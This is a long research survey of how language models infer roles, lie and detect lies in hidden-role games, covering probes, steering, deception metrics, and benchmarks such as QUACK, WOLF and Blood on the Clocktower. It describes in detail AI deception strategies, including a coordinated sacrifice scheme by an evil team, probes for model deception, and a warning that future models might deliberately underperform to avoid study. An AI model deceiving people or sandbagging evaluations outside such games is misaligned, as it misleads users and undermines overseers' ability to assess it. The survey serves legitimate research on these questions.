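Asking a model playing a werewolf whom it suspects may not explain a bad vote, because the answer can leave out information the model has already inferred. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed three open-weight language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The activations usually contained more accurate information about other players than the models' answers did, but the models used it poorly when they acted. The best evidence about their actions comes from simple two-player games, and The Chameleon is the only game in the study with hidden roles.

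### The Chameleon

In The Chameleon, the players see a category and 16 possible secret words, and everyone except the chameleon learns which word is the secret. Players take turns giving a one-word clue related to the secret word, and each hears the clues given before theirs. They then vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote picks someone else, or if it is caught but guesses the secret word. The other players therefore need clues that are clear enough for them to recognise one another but too vague for the chameleon to use. The researchers left out the discussion before the vote, so the only evidence about roles in a four-player game is the four clues.

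An earlier study of the game, *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025), had each of several models play 100 games against itself. With GPT-5, the chameleon's opponents voted it out 64 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, but they never won because a caught chameleon always guessed the word. They could have won about 23 per cent of games (1/4 × 15/16) by agreeing to give meaningless clues and all vote for the first player. With GPT-4.1, the first clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85 per cent of the time. The players could infer a hidden role but did not allow for what the chameleon would infer from their clues, which is a problem of second-order belief.

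### Reading the chameleon's identity

To train probes for the chameleon's identity, Sobotka and colleagues collected 1,168 four-player games. They recorded a list of activations, h, from one layer of the model as it processed the last token of its prompt. The probe turns these into a probability for each player:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax makes the results positive and scales them to add up to one. The researchers trained only W and b, not the language model, using the true identities in 65 per cent of the games. They used another 15 per cent to choose settings such as the layer, and tested the probe on the remaining 230 or so games. They also asked the model the same question in words.

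Probes were more accurate than stated beliefs on four of the five quantities in the main comparison. One was the chameleon's identity, and another was an opponent's card in a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and 20 cards. The other two were the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium in matrix games, in which two players each choose one of two actions and a table gives their points. Probes weren't tested on the fifth quantity, the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers instead compared the activations with the model's own numerical representations of the 16 words, a cruder method that was less accurate than asking the model. They plot the accuracies without stating the figures.

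The probe's lead does not prove that the model knew who the chameleon was and failed to say so, because the probe had learned from hundreds of games with the right answers, while the model had to answer without examples. The random baseline is also too low. It guesses among all four players and is right a quarter of the time, but a player who knows it is not the chameleon can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time.

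Alternatively, the probe may work out the answer itself from facts stored in the activations. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier on the raw game information, such as past actions and the table of points. This classifier came close to the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which anyone can estimate by counting past actions. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, so the model had evidently done some of the computation itself. But the researchers ran this control only on matrix games with Llama. The equivalent in The Chameleon would be a classifier trained on the clue words alone, since the chameleon may simply be the player whose word fits worst with the others.

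### Do the beliefs follow the evidence?

An accurate belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), compares a model's updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. Let bₜ(z) be the probability, after clue t, that player z is the chameleon. For any two players z and z′,

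observed update = log[bₜ(z)/bₜ(z′)] − log[bₜ₋₁(z)/bₜ₋₁(z′)]

expected update = log[P(clue | z is the chameleon)/P(clue | z′ is the chameleon)]

BCC = correlation between observed and expected updates, over many games and pairs of players.

Suppose the model gives players 2 and 3 a probability of 0.30 each, and player 2 then says a word that a chameleon would choose 4 per cent of the time and any other player would choose 1 per cent of the time. The expected update is log 4, or 1.39. If the model changes its probabilities to 0.40 for player 2 and 0.20 for player 3, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69, which is half the expected update. A model that always updated by half the expected amount would still have a perfect BCC of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. Researchers therefore also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which would be 0.5 here.

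In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, every model had a BCC above 0 and a slope below 1, so they tended to update in the right direction but not far enough. Sobotka and colleagues found that the BCC of decoded beliefs started higher than that of stated beliefs but fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in matrix games, and by turn three in both poker and The Chameleon.

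The fall in The Chameleon is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated the expected updates from the speaking model's own probabilities for each word, depending on who the chameleon was, so an observer with a different but reasonable idea of how chameleons talk would score badly. Later clues may also reveal less about roles, in which case noise would lower the correlation even if the model updated as well as before. The matrix games give clearer evidence because the prompt states how each type of opponent plays. There, Llama's slope began near 1 and later fell below it, so the model increasingly under-reacted to what its opponent did.

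Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that the beliefs Llama 3.1 70B stated during two-player poker were slightly closer to those implied by the cards alone than to those implied by the cards and the opponent's actions together. This weakness could hurt its play in hidden-role games, where most of the evidence is the other players' behaviour.

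### Changing a belief to see whether the action changes

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models used it, Sobotka and colleagues "steered" them by adding a probe's learned direction to their activations. In poker, for example, they pushed a model towards representing an opponent's card as high. They then checked whether its action probabilities moved closer to those in games where the opponent really held a high card and bet accordingly. A push with no useful effect would pass this test about half the time.

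Steering passed the test in about 70 per cent of matrix games, but only about 50 per cent of the time for gpt-oss in poker. Any movement in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass, so even a 70 per cent pass rate indicates only a modest influence.

For The Chameleon, the researchers steered towards a different secret word rather than a different chameleon. They took the steering direction from the crude comparison with word representations because they had no trained probe. A weak effect may therefore be due to a poor direction, and it doesn't show whether players act on beliefs about roles.

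A better steering direction can change play in this game. Karabag and colleagues told players to reveal either a little or a lot, then steered with the difference between the resulting activations. This direction controlled how openly players spoke rather than what they believed about each other. Steering Llama's players towards concealment cut a caught chameleon's success at guessing the word from 86 to 48 per cent. But the players became harder for one another to recognise, and they voted out the chameleon in 21 per cent of games instead of 44.

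Outside games, whether steering changes a model's behaviour depends on which internal representation researchers steer. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), steering along directions that separate true statements from false ones reliably changed behaviour. In *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), a probe could decode a model's assessment of whether a problem was solvable, but steering that assessment left the final solutions unchanged. Researchers would therefore have to test directly whether steering a model's belief about another player's role changes how it plays.

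Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act on a richer representation than the one a probe finds. They argue that the model still failed to turn belief into action, because it did not use accurate information that was available in an easily readable form. That is a fair criticism of the model's play, but the decoded belief may not be the one that guides its choices.

### How much would a model gain by acting on its beliefs?

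The researchers also measured the gap without changing any activations. They used the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy to calculate the best response, which is the action with the highest expected score. Suppose action A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 4 and 5. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.6, A earns 5.6 points on average and B earns 4.4. A model that chooses A 70 per cent of the time averages 5.24, so always choosing A would raise its average by 0.36 points.

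Best-responding to the decoded belief would have given the model a higher payoff in about 95 per cent of matrix games, but this figure doesn't measure the size of the gain. The researchers compared the best response's payoff with the expected payoff under the model's probabilities for both actions, so even a model that chose the best response 99 per cent of the time would gain slightly by always choosing it.

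However, Llama had a clear bias towards the label A. It often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still preferred A. A similar bias towards a player's name or number could distort votes in a hidden-role game, so researchers should shuffle these too.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt weakened the models' bias towards particular letters and changed their actions considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their scores. Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by best-responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the letter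 bias.

Models can also act well when a probe finds little information about the opponent's type. In one version of the matrix games, the prompt gave two possible tables of points, and the model had to work out from them how each type of opponent would play. The probe identified the opponent's type least accurately in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time. Llama may have worked directly from the opponent's past actions without first inferring its type.

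These results carry over only partly to hidden-role games. A villager who votes to eliminate someone other than the player it most suspects may well be making a mistake, but a werewolf often has to act against what it knows, and Merlin may approve a bad team to stay hidden. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* therefore distinguishes harmful departures from a belief from justified ones and from deliberate deception. But the beliefs it examines come from a program outside the model, so the low agreement between belief and action in its Werewolf games is not evidence of what the model represented internally.

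### Decoding what another player believes

Knowing whom the other players suspect requires a second-order belief, not just knowledge of who the chameleon is. None of Sobotka and colleagues' probes decoded a second-order belief. The closest evidence comes from false-belief stories, in which a character misses an event and so holds an outdated belief. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues decoded such a character's belief from the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models, and steering along the probe's direction changed the models' answers. Later work found that these representations were sensitive to irrelevant changes to the prompt.

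Even a reliable probe of this kind might not detect anything specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief tasks. One group of the model's components detects that a representation no longer matches the world, and another retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when an outdated photograph replaced the person with the false belief, and in tasks that used no natural language. A general mechanism could still help an imposter keep track of what each crewmate knows. But to find out whether a probe trained in Among Us is specific to beliefs, researchers should test it on a security camera that stopped recording before the murder as well as on a crewmate who left the room.

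The suspicions that Karpov and colleagues collected from Mafia players could serve as labels for a probe that predicts another player's reported suspicions from one player's activations. The most useful cases would be players who have behaved alike but seen different things. The probe would differ from one that detects lying, since honest players need second-order beliefs too.

### Before and after training

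None of the probed models had been trained in the games they played, so the results do not show whether models learn to represent roles by playing. No published study appears to have probed a language model before and after training in a hidden-role game. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they measured the roles that models named instead of probing the models, and the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. Kopparapu and colleagues tracked how well an agent's memory predicted roles during training in Hidden Agenda, but the training itself pushed role information into the memory.

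Training might also change a model's stated reasoning more than its actions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), language models' actions often departed from their reasoning. Imitation and reinforcement learning with rewards for individual steps improved the style of their reasoning, but their play remained inaccurate.

The Among Us crewmates of Sarkar and colleagues lost their ability to identify the imposter when trained mainly to win, but the researchers measured this loss only by the model's answers about whom to vote for. A good first test would be to fit separate probes to the model before and after that training, using the same recorded games. This could show whether the information about the imposter had disappeared or the model had stopped using it. If a probe could still identify the imposter after training, steering the model along the probe's direction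 might restore the correct votes.

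## How well do language models lie and detect lies?

The simplest measure of lying in a hidden-role game is how often a model wins in the deceptive role. But a werewolf can win without lying well, because the villagers may vote each other out on their own. Researchers have therefore also labelled individual statements as honest or deceptive, checked statements against the game's log, and compared models with human players. The newest models can plan and carry out elaborate deceptions as a team. Whether models lie better than they detect lies depends largely on how researchers measure each skill.

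A false statement isn't necessarily a lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. An imposter who fills a meeting with true but irrelevant facts deceives without lying. The paper also describes hallucination, in which a model makes something up by mistake, as lying without deception. That contradicts its definition of lying, since a model that hallucinates doesn't intend to say anything false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a narrower term, "knowing falsehoods", for statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes hallucinations and misleading truths.

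### Checking statements against the log

The game program in *QUACK* logs which room every player is in at every step. After a game, GPT-5.5 splits what players said in meetings into separate claims, such as where someone was or whom the speaker saw. A fixed program then checks each claim against the log for the period it describes. A person reviewed 200 of these claims and found both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199.

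Suppose a Duck, the game's imposter, kills a Goose in the storeroom. The table shows how this kind of check would treat four claims made at the next meeting.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Duck claims to have been in the kitchen | It was in the storeroom | False | Lie |
| A Goose claims to have been in the kitchen | It was in the hall and misremembers | False | Hallucination |
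| The Duck claims to have been in the kitchen the whole time | It stopped there briefly before the murder | Near miss | Lie built on a fact |
| The Duck mentions passing through the storeroom | It did, and killed the Goose there | True | Strategic omission |

The game log can show whether a claim is true, but not whether the speaker meant to mislead. In 270 games among GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 22.1 per cent of the Ducks' checkable claims were false. The Geese had no reason to lie, yet 15.1 per cent of their claims about locations and sightings were false. If Ducks make honest mistakes about as often as Geese do, only about a third of the Ducks' false claims were lies. This estimate is rough because the figure for Ducks also covers other kinds of claim.

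*QUACK* counts a false claim as sophisticated only if it is a near miss. Only 1.3 per cent of the Ducks' false claims qualified, and the paper concludes that even the strongest models lie crudely. However, the Geese can't see the log, so they may have no way to check a lie that the program can refute immediately, such as a Duck's claim to have been alone in an empty room. The paper acknowledges that measuring how convincing a lie is would require opponents who respond to it, and suggests using people as some of the players.

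The players ejected the Duck after 75.2 per cent of the meetings in which it had told a checkable lie. The lie may not have been the reason, since someone could have seen the murder. A comparison with meetings in which the Duck told no such lie would help to show whether lying led to the ejections. The rate of false claims is also a poor guide to success. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32.2 per cent of its games as the Duck and Claude Opus 4.7 won 13.3 per cent, but their rates of false claims were similar, at 24.5 and 19.8 per cent.

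### Labelling statements without a log

Werewolf has no rooms or movements to check, so researchers need another way to label statements as honest or deceptive. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues asked each speaker to assess its own honesty and every other player to judge whether the statement was deceptive. Their categories of deception are omission, distortion, fabrication and misdirection, so their method can count misleading omissions that a check against the game log would miss. But it relies on speakers to report their own deception, and a model that hallucinates may sincerely report that it was honest.

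In 100 games with 7,230 statements, Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31 per cent of their turns. The other players' judgements were about 52 per cent accurate, which may be worse than if they had called every statement honest. Doing so would be right at least 69 per cent of the time if no role deceived more often than the Werewolves.

The players' precision, the share of their accusations of deception that were correct, was 71 to 73 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If b is the share of statements that are deceptive and f the share that players flag, a precision of 0.72 gives

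accuracy = 1 − b + 0.44f.

For the accuracy to be 0.52, b must be at least 0.48, well above the Werewolves' 31 per cent. The figures therefore probably cover different sets of judgements, and don't clearly measure how well the models detect lies. Suspicion over whole games is more informative, and rose from about 52 to over 60 per cent for Werewolves but settled at 44 to 46 per cent for Villagers and the Doctor.

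Another shortcut is to treat everything a werewolf says as deceptive. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, show why this can mislead. They studied 5,404 public statements by 12 models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. A simple text classifier could tell the wolf side from the good side with 85.7 per cent accuracy. But within the good side, the same kind of classifier could tell Seers and other special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8 per cent accuracy. It had probably learned how players in different roles talk, since a Seer, unlike a villager, has inspections to report.

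Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their dictionary. Three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3. Wolves scored 0.42 higher for excessive self-defence and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy.

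Five language models tried to tell from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager, after seeing two examples from each side. They were right 60.8 to 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The statements therefore contain clues to the speaker's role, but these aren't necessarily signs of lying. Nobody checked which statements were false, and wolves also differ from villagers in what they know and want.

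### Deceiving without words

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, studied a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where two imposters and six crewmates see and move through a three-dimensional world. They identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, from inventing an alibi to pretending to do a task, and used a language model to find these acts in the logs. They also cite Milkowski and Weninger (2026), who found in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that imposters in a text version of the game rely more on equivocation than on outright lies.

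In 192 matches with two models, the acts most closely associated with an imposter win were killing when no one could see (a correlation of 0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Inventing alibis had almost no association with winning (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception is more decisive than verbal deception. But imposters win by killing crewmates, so the number of hidden kills would be expected to rise with wins even if hiding them made no difference.

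Pretending to do tasks is a clearer case of deception, because it serves mainly to fool observers. In a larger comparison of 12 models, the three best imposters faked tasks 12.6 times per game and the three worst 1.9 times. In the 192 earlier matches, however, imposters who faked tasks more often were slightly less likely to win (−0.07). Capable models may fake tasks more often without that being the reason they win.

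The software around a model also affects the results. When Ahn and colleagues changed how crewmates' memory and planning worked, the imposters' win rate fell from 60 to 25 per cent, although GPT-4.1-mini controlled every player. A win rate therefore depends on the model's tools and opponents as well as the model itself.

### Comparing models with people

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o with 28 games played by people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in which at least one suspect was a mafioso.

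| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4 | 46.4 |
| Day 2 | 51.4 | 57.1 |
| Day 3 | 68.8 | 73.9 |
| Day 4 | 78.0 | 62.5 |
| All transcripts | 52.3 | 58.6 |
| Random guess | 37.8 | 40.3 |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people because they were harder to detect, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The overall gap of 6.4 points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points even if every transcript is treated as independent. Many transcripts come from the same games, so the true uncertainty is larger. On day 4, people were harder to detect than the models, though only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

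The two sets of games also differ in how much the players wrote. People wrote about 73 messages per game, averaging six words each, for a total of about 430 words. The models wrote about 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, for a total of nearly 30,000. Detecting a mafioso is a different task in each set, and its difficulty depends on the innocent players as well as the guilty ones. If every GPT-4o player sounds alike, the mafiosi will blend in without any skill at lying. A better comparison would put people and models in the same games and have people judge both.

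### Do models deceive better than they detect?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave the best-known evidence that they do. They ran 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us in April 2025, using 18 models, with two imposters and five crewmates in each game. Every model had two Elo ratings, one based on its wins as an imposter and one on its wins as a crewmate. Under the Elo system, an imposter rated Rᵢ facing crewmates with an average rating of R꜀ should win with probability

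1 / (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each game, the ratings move towards values that would have predicted the result better. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were similar to those of weaker models. The researchers concluded that progress was improving deception more than detection.

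The ratings could show this pattern even if models were equally good at deceiving and detecting. The seats seem to have gone to models at random, so each model was either one of two imposters or one of five crewmates. If a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths, a model's skill affects the result two and a half times as much when it is an imposter as when it is a crewmate. Strong models would then stand out more in their deception ratings than in their detection ratings. Crewmates can also win by finishing tasks, without detecting anyone.

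In a separate set of 400 games, apparently with one model on each side, Llama 3.3 70B did better as an imposter and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. The difference in team size can't explain this result as easily, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Mirakhor measured players' beliefs in AmongUs-X and found the opposite trend. Larger open models detected imposters better but did not deceive better. Among closed models, the strongest group detected imposters better than the cheaper group but deceived about equally well. A model's win-based rating as an imposter correlated at 0.22 with how well it deceived and 0.47 with how well it survived, so a "deception rating" based on wins may measure something other than deception.

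Other recent results show that newer models can be good at detecting lies. In *QUACK*, the Geese's votes were right 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a Goose voting at random with five players left. Some Geese had seen incriminating events, though, so this isn't purely a test of judging what people say.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection from dialogue more directly. It used 250 generated five-player Avalon games without Merlin or other special roles. In each game, one good player, the Investigator, has to name the two evil players among the other four. A random guess is right one time in six. On 25 held-out games, Claude Opus 5.5 named both evil players in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, named both in 12 games before training, with the better of two prompts, and in 18 after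 training.

The training used written examples of an Investigator's reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct names, among other things. The model may have learned to spot artificial clues, because language models wrote the dialogue and the researchers assigned each speaker a tactic, with some tactics reserved for evil players. Its skill carried over only partly to 20 games played by people. Its F1 score over individual rounds rose from 0.43 to 0.58. At the end of the game it named exactly the right pair 35 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the untrained model given the same prompt and 40 per cent given the other prompt.

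Ahn and colleagues found that models which won more as imposters also won more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71 across 12 models and 1,152 matches. In their 192 earlier matches, only 7 of the crewmates' 105 wins came from voting out the imposters, and the other 98 came from finishing tasks. If the larger set was similar, the correlation mostly reflects general competence at the game and is weak evidence that lying and detecting lies improve together.

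The evidence doesn't support a general rule that models deceive better than they detect lies. Win-based ratings of models from early 2025 showed this pattern, but direct measures of belief from 2026 suggest the opposite. The two skills also have no common scale, so it is unclear what "better" means. Human players could provide a scale if researchers measured how often people fool the same detectors and catch the same liars.

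### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

Public competitions give a more current picture of overall play. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places for Werewolf on Kaggle's Game Arena in January 2026. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, describes the models noticing when a player's votes contradicted their public claims and using this to win over teammates. The leaderboard gives each model one rating, so it doesn't separate this skill from skill at lying.

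*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf in which each player's role has a special power or handicap. The evil players know one another, and one of them, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon in a daytime vote. They have to allow for false information, which the rules can produce as well as liars.

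GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the best of the models Patel tested. It finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, which implies that it would win about 92 per cent of games between them.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the whole evil team against a good team played by Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. Its teammate, the Baron, had a power that worked even after death. The Baron privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, because if the Baron were executed, an Undertaker (a good player who learns the role of anyone executed) might confirm the accusation.

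The Demon made the accusation and the good players executed the Baron. The real Undertaker then truthfully announced that the dead player had been the Baron. The good players concluded that the Demon must be a genuine Investigator and trusted it more than any other player. It kept killing them at night until evil won.

Almost everything the players said in this scheme was true, including the accusation and the Undertaker's report. The main lie was the Demon's claim about its own role, which the true statements made believable. A benchmark that counted false statements would miss most of the deception. Hallucination is also an unlikely explanation, because the Baron's message set out in advance what another player would learn and what the rest would conclude. This is explicit second-order reasoning, though Patel picked the game as a striking example and doesn't report how often such plans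 occur.

Whether the good team should have believed the Demon depends on how often evil players sacrifice a teammate. Suppose the others initially give the Investigator an even chance of being genuine, and a genuine Investigator's accusation is always correct. If a false Investigator would accuse a teammate in one game in ten, the Undertaker's report raises the chance that this one is genuine to 10/11. If a false Investigator would do so in half of all games, the chance rises only to 2/3.

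Patel's ratings combine skill at lying, detecting lies, remembering long discussions and coordinating with teammates, so they don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead came from lying. Every team also consisted of copies of one model, which may predict one another more easily than they would predict other models. Testing mixed teams and rating good and evil roles separately would help to distinguish these abilities.

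### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

The rules of a hidden-role game permit lying and usually reward it, so a model that lies when playing a werewolf is doing what it was asked to do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the objection that Among Us requires deception to win, and that models' training data probably included material about the game. Ahn and colleagues call their results "game-bounded" because an act that looks deceptive, such as pretending to do a task, may just be good play. Saad and colleagues have not tested their detector on deception outside Avalon.

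Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reply that the game stands in for real situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goal. They gave the models only the rules, with no examples of deception or advice about it, so the models had to work out their own methods.

Probes provide some evidence that lying in games is linked to lying elsewhere. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the activations of Phi-4 as it processed prompts about pretending to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to Among Us. The chance that a probe scored a deceptive example higher than an honest one was 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probes did not work on ordinary false answers to factual questions, perhaps because the model wasn't trying to be dishonest.

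This suggests that pretending to be dishonest and deceiving crewmates have something in common inside the model. But the label "deceptive" applied almost exactly to the imposters, and each imposter's prompt stated its role, so the probes may have detected imposters rather than individual deceptions, as the researchers acknowledge. When they tried to make imposters more honest by steering related features, small changes had no effect and large ones made the models hallucinate.

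Hollinsworth and colleagues used lies from Among Us as one of 28 sources of training data for probes that also detected sabotage by coding agents. With so many sources, it isn't clear how much the Among Us data contributed.

These games are better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do. A team that can carry out the Clocktower scheme has planning skills that would also be useful for deceiving people outside a game, but its success doesn't show that it would choose to deceive them. Poor lying in a game isn't very reassuring either, because the software around the model may be limiting its performance, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso warn that future models might deliberately play badly to avoid study.

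Researchers could study a model's inclination to lie by giving an imposter the same goal but forbidding it to make false statements. They could check its claims against the log and compare its rate of false claims with the crewmates', to allow for honest mistakes. If the imposter still made many more false claims than the crewmates, its lying would not depend on the game's permission. Researchers would also need to count misleading omissions, since an imposter that obeyed the ban could switch to those.

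## How do hidden-role games compare with purely competitive games?

Chess and two-player poker are purely competitive because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Players of hidden-role games also have to decide whom to help and whom to believe.

The extra uncertainty might give agents more reason to learn what others know and believe. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training the same model on a hidden-role game and on a purely competitive one, then measuring how well it infers beliefs. Zhang and colleagues trained models on six games, all with hidden roles. Sobotka and colleagues probed the same models in poker and The Chameleon, without training them on either game. The closest evidence comes from a competition that included both kinds of game and from a study that trained copies of one model on different games.

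### Differences besides the hidden roles

*MINDGAMES* describes a competition that drew 944 agents from 76 teams and used four games. In Colonel Blotto, the purely competitive game, two players each divide 20 troops among three battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and whoever takes more battlefields wins the round. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, players chat and then privately choose whether to cooperate with each of the others. In Codenames, two teams of two race to find their own words on a shared board, guided by one-word clues from the member who knows which words are theirs. The fourth game, Secret Mafia, is the only one with hidden roles.

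| Game | Players | Communication | Teammates | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | none | none | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | free chat | none | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | one word and a number | one, known to all | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | free chat | known only to the mafia | 50.3% |

Mafia differs from Blotto in its number of players, its use of language, its teams, the secrecy of those teams and how noisy its results are. Any of these differences could explain why an agent does well at one game and badly at the other. The other two games help a little in separating these factors, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has conversation but no teams, and the teams in Codenames are not secret. But no two of the four games differ only in whether roles are hidden.

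The number of players matters even for something as simple as invalid moves. If each Blotto player errs independently and equally often, an error rate of 8.5 per cent per game means that a player gets through a game cleanly with probability √0.915. Six such players would produce an error in 1 − 0.915³, or 23 per cent, of games. So nearly half of Mafia's error rate could come from having more players, with no difference in how hard the game is for each of them. (The Prisoner's Dilemma has no errors because the program replaces any invalid move with cooperation.)

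With more players, a win is also less reliable evidence of what one player did, for both researchers and learning algorithms. To detect a difference of δ between two win rates near one half, at two standard errors, a researcher needs about 2/δ² games for each. That is 50 games for each if a better decision raises the chance of winning by 20 points in a two-player game, but 1,250 if the same improvement adds only 4 points in a six-player game.

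Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafiosi, which the organisers attribute to training that favours truthfulness. A Blotto player can mislead an opponent without saying anything false. A model might therefore do worse at Mafia than at Blotto because it avoids lying, even if it infers beliefs equally well in both.

### Did skill at one game predict skill at another?

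The competition's results don't allow a comparison of Mafia with Blotto, because Mafia had a separate track with separate agents. Five agents in the small-model division played all three of the other games. The table gives their TrueSkill ratings, which start at 25 and change after every match.

| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 |
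| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 |
| Corleone | 17.4 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Odyssean | 5.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 |

The rank correlation between the five agents' results in Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlations between Codenames and those two games are close to zero (−0.1 and 0.1). With only five agents, even a correlation of 0.7 could easily occur by chance.

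Errors also distort the lower half of the Blotto ranking, although the organisers consider Blotto one of their cleaner games. Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games through invalid moves. Corleone's agent won about 73 games, but its opponents forfeited 71 of the games it played. Its rating is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could predict how an opponent would allocate troops.

The problem is worse in Mafia. The top agent among small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other agents made errors in 129 of them. Of the three teams that entered the small-model divisions of both tracks, RLGaming did best at both Blotto and Mafia. But it used a fine-tuned Llama model for one and a fine-tuned Qwen model for the other, so its success may reflect the team's engineering more than any skill the games share.

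Kelly reports that, outside the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's leaderboards for both chess and Werewolf in early 2026. The simplest explanation is that stronger general-purpose models do better at most things, and results from two models in one family aren't enough to show that chess and Werewolf draw on a common ability to infer beliefs.

### How Revac won at Mafia

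An agent called Revac won the open Mafia division, which had no limit on model size. Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) explain in *Revac* that they built it by prompting a language model in stages, without training it. A reviewer first analyses the game in private and estimates everyone's role, and a second stage writes the public message or casts the vote.

Between turns, Revac keeps a written profile of each player and a graph of how the players treat one another. An accusation adds a negative link from one player to another, a defence adds a positive link, and a vote adds a strongly negative one. In the final version, another stage chooses a tone, such as aggressive, withdrawn or sceptical.

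In one published example, player 0 claims to be the Detective and to have identified player 3 as a mafioso, and player 3 makes the same claim about player 0. Nobody died in the night. Player 4 claims to be the Doctor and to have saved player 3, while player 5 claims to be the Doctor and to have saved itself. Revac found player 4's story suspiciously convenient and concluded, correctly, that players 3 and 4 were the mafiosi. The mafia was unlikely to have attacked its own member, and player 5's story explains why nobody died without assuming such an attack. Revac inferred these roles from an alliance between players, which cannot exist in a two-player game.

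Arya and colleagues tested three versions of the agent on 13 prepared situations, with three language models. Adding the profiles and graph raised the share of roles identified correctly from 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-5, and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Kimi K2. For comparison, a villager in the six-player game who knows its own role and calls everyone else a mafioso scores 0.5.

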